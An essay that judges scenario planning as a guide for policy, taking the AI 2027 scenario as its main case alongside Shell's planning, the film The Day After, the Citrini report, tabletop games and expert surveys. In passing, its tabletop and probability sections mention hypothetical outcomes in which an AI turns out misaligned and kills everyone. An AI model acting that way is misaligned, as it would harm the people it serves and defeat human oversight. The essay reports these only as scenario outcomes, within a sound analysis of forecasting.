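Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician at the RAND Corporation, began writing scenarios because nobody had experience of nuclear war. His colleagues' attempts to turn strategy into a science frustrated him. He wanted invented case histories to give planners what he called "ersatz experience". AI 2027 makes a similar argument when it compares its scenario to war games over Taiwan.

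Kahn's argument doesn't require any one scenario to be likely. An officer can learn from an imaginary crisis as long as it works the way a real one would. But an imaginary crisis reflects its author's beliefs about how crises work, so the officer may learn the author's mistakes. Several scenarios with different assumptions give some protection against this.

The oil company Royal Dutch Shell took up the method in the late 1960s. Pierre Wack and his colleagues prepared managers for more than one future, and the company coped well when oil prices jumped in 1973. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used scenario planning.

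Shell's success is little more than a famous anecdote, because many companies have used scenarios and people remember the one that was prepared for the 1973 oil crisis. Phadnis and colleagues mention a study in which firms that used scenario planning grew faster, but strong firms may be more likely to have a planning department.

Shell's experience also suggests that the stories alone weren't enough. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, its later scenarios were perhaps less brilliant but had more effect because senior leaders had taken ownership of them. Even then, the company had to train people and redesign its business planning. The LessWrong overview *Scenario planning* reports that Arie de Geus, who ran strategic planning at Shell, concluded that most of the benefit came from the decisions people worked through afterwards. A congressional staffer who reads AI 2027 has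 no comparable planning process in which to use it.

Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warned in *The Rise of the Futurists* that policymakers were using fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI, and that futurists often stop thinking in probabilities altogether. Kokotajlo and his colleagues did publish probabilities for *AI 2027*, but they put most of them in supplements and footnotes, where a reader in a hurry wouldn't find them.

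### The Day After

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and nearby Lawrence, is the best-documented case of a frightening story reaching both a president and the public. The American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983 to an estimated 80 to 100 million people. Supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties. Conservatives complained that the film would frighten Americans into disarming.

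Ronald Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David almost six weeks before its broadcast. He called it very effective and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). Accounts of the film's influence often stop there. He went on to write that America had to "do all we can to have a deterrent" and see that there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

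Historians disagree about how the film affected Reagan's policy. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, an article named after the film, argues that the events of that autumn, including the screening, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan did become more conciliatory towards Moscow. But Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, found no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on putting new missiles in Europe and sped up research on missile defence. The two countries did not resume arms talks for more than a year.

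The same autumn, the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a first strike. Either event could have alarmed Reagan without the film. A historian in The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* called it an exaggeration to say that the film changed the course of the Cold War, though he thought it was one factor among many. That seems about right. Reagan recorded his reaction in his diary on the day, which is much better evidence than anyone has about Vance and AI 2027, but it still doesn't settle whether the film affected policy.

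The effect on the public is clearer. For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of its broadcast, and found that views on nuclear weapons hardly changed. They may have changed little partly because up to eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze. The one surprise was that Reagan benefited, as presidents often do when the country feels threatened. In GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023), Craig conceded that the shift in opinion was only nominal.

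Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked about other things and found larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People thought about nuclear war more and were more likely to say they would do something about it, but they felt less able to make a difference. Saffron Huang's friend, who found AI 2027 discouraging, would fit this pattern. Many of the changes in the survey also appeared in people who hadn't watched, so the publicity must have caused part of them.

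Viewers also used the film to confirm what they already thought. Overpeck describes two families who agreed that it was a film against deterrence, but one considered it propaganda and the other hoped it would wake people up. Right after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz said on ABC that the film showed why the administration's policy was correct. Any official can do the same with a scenario that has no recommendations. The race ending of AI 2027 could persuade one reader that the United States must slow down and another that it must guard its AI models and stay ahead.

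### The Citrini report

In February 2026, Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a report that James van Geelen and an outside co-author, Alap Shah, wrote as if from the near future. In it, AI agents replace well-paid office workers, who stop spending. Output keeps growing, but the money never reaches ordinary households, which the authors call "Ghost GDP". American unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index falls 38% from its peak.

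The scenario was presented as a thought exercise, not a prediction. Millions of people still viewed it, and shares in large technology and financial companies reportedly fell because of it. Economics writers attacked its logic within days.

The fall in share prices doesn't prove that a story can move powerful people, because share prices move for many reasons on any given day, though its timing is easier to check than that of a politician's change of mind. Investors may also have sold without believing the story. If a scenario raises an investor's estimate of the chance of a 38% crash from 1% to 3%, that change alone justifies a price about 0.8% lower. Others may have sold only because they expected everyone else to. Still, the episode suggests that people will act on something even when it is called a scenario, so authors can't rely on the label to prevent misunderstanding.

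### Playing through the scenario

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise addresses one weakness of a written story, because players can change the plot from April 2027 onwards. The games don't all follow the published scenario. The AI Futures Project reports that there are always cyberattacks and that China sometimes invades Taiwan. In some games, governments aren't paying attention and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI turns out to be misaligned in some games and obedient in others. Someone who has played twice has therefore seen that the ending isn't fixed, which a reader of the race ending might not realise.

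A hundred tabletop games that all begin with a superhuman coder in April 2027 can't show how likely that beginning is. The share that end in disaster doesn't measure the probability of disaster either, because it depends on who played and what the organisers think AIs can do.

The group says that it and many participants have found the games helpful, but people tend to say that about anything they have just spent four enjoyable hours doing, so this is weak evidence that the games improve decisions. A better test would be inexpensive to run. The organisers could ask everyone who signs up for their probabilities and preferred policies, randomly choose half of them to play first, and ask both halves again a month later. They could then score any short-term forecasts against events, as Mellers and colleagues did.

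### Other formats

The Centre for Future Generations built a set of AI scenarios instead of one. It began in August 2024 with 25 factors that might matter to policymakers and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether one developer is a year ahead of everyone else, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, sign a binding agreement. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten. The British government used a similar method for its scenarios of AI in 2030, and an OECD working paper on foresight also describes exploring several plausible futures with a variety of people.

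A reader of such a set can see which assumptions separate a good outcome from a bad one, but not how likely those assumptions are. The centre says that its scenarios aren't predictive, and it left out worlds with powerful, freely available AI models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. That choice is sensible for planning, but it means that the share of bad scenarios isn't an estimate of risk. Ten scenarios are also harder to remember than one, which may be why none of these sets has had an audience close to that of AI 2027.

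Expert surveys do give probabilities from people who didn't write the scenario, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the combined answers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date for every occupation was 2116. It is hard to see why an AI that can do every task would need another 69 years to do every job. A survey also gives an official a date without an explanation, so she can't tell what would change it.

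Forecasters who publish probabilities and update them, as the AI Futures Project does, are easier to hold to account because anyone can check their forecasts later. But readers can't learn from a median date what the world would be like when it came, or what anyone could do about it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a series of essays from June 2024, comes closest to AI 2027 in subject. Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, thought AGI by 2027 was plausible and expected the American government to become deeply involved. Because he set this out as an argument, a reader can reject his claims about the government and keep the ones about computing power. A story combines those claims, and separating them takes some effort. But an essay can leave gaps that an author would notice when writing out events month by month, such as what the president does.

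### Making scenarios more useful

Each of these formats supplies something the others lack, and Tetlock and the foresight scholar Peter Scoblic have proposed combining two of them. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes how planners would write several scenarios and forecasters would then answer clusters of questions that give early signs of which one is coming. Good Judgment's *A Better Crystal Ball* explains that policymakers would then have a range of possible futures and continuing updates on which looked most likely.

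The range of scenarios has to cover the assumptions people dispute. AI 2027 has two endings, but they share everything up to October 2027, so a reader of both sees only one account of how fast research speeds up. A scenario in which automated coding leads to ten years of slow progress would have been more informative than a second ending to the same takeoff. The few rival scenarios that other people sent in covered some of the disputed assumptions, but hardly anyone saw them.

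A scenario should give the probability of an event next to its description. In a podcast more than a year after publication, Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%. Readers needed that figure next to the passage in which this happens. Giving the probability of each major step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, would also help, because readers could then multiply the numbers and see how quickly the combined probability falls.

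Scenario writers could easily mark what they invented. Kokotajlo and his colleagues knew which parts of AI 2027 were forecasts and which they had added to move the story along. They could have shown readers the difference with another typeface or a symbol in the margin. This would have weakened the story's effect a little, but that is acceptable in a document that officials are meant to take seriously.

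AI 2027 already does well at making dated predictions that readers can check. Such predictions are most useful when the author says in advance what a hit or a miss would mean. Suppose an official gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance. She thinks AI has an 80% chance of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one by the middle of 2027 if a fast takeoff is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If AI invents one by then, her estimate of a fast takeoff should rise to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. If it doesn't, her estimate should fall to about 10%. A benchmark score that is equally likely in either case would leave her estimate at 30%, however impressive it looked.

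An official also has to decide what to do before the results of the checks are known. Popper, Lempert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasts and decisions*, argue that when the future is uncertain enough, the goal should be better decisions rather than better predictions. The usual approach is to look for plans that do reasonably well in every case, as the transport planners did with their roads and ports. The table roughly applies this approach to three proposed futures for AI.

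| Measure | Fast takeoff (AI 2027) | Gradual change (AI as Normal Technology) | Mediocre AI everywhere (Slopworld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard AI models against theft | Vital | Useful | Slightly useful |
| Make companies report serious AI incidents | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Test AI before it replaces experts | Too slow to matter much | Useful | Vital |
| Pause the most advanced AI for years | Possibly vital | Very costly | Little effect |

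Incident reporting is worth having in all three futures, so an official can support it without knowing which is coming. titotal's advice to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty works well here. It doesn't settle whether to pause, because a pause could save everyone in one future and waste years of medical and economic progress in another. That decision requires an estimate of how likely the fast takeoff is.

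The estimate of how likely a fast takeoff is may not need to be very precise. Suppose a pause would do harm C, and would prevent harm L if a fast takeoff was coming. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of a fast takeoff is greater than C/L. Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If C/L is 5%, both should favour a pause, and more work on the forecast wouldn't change the decision. If C/L is 30%, the decision depends on which of them is right, and a vivid scenario based on either forecast won't settle that.
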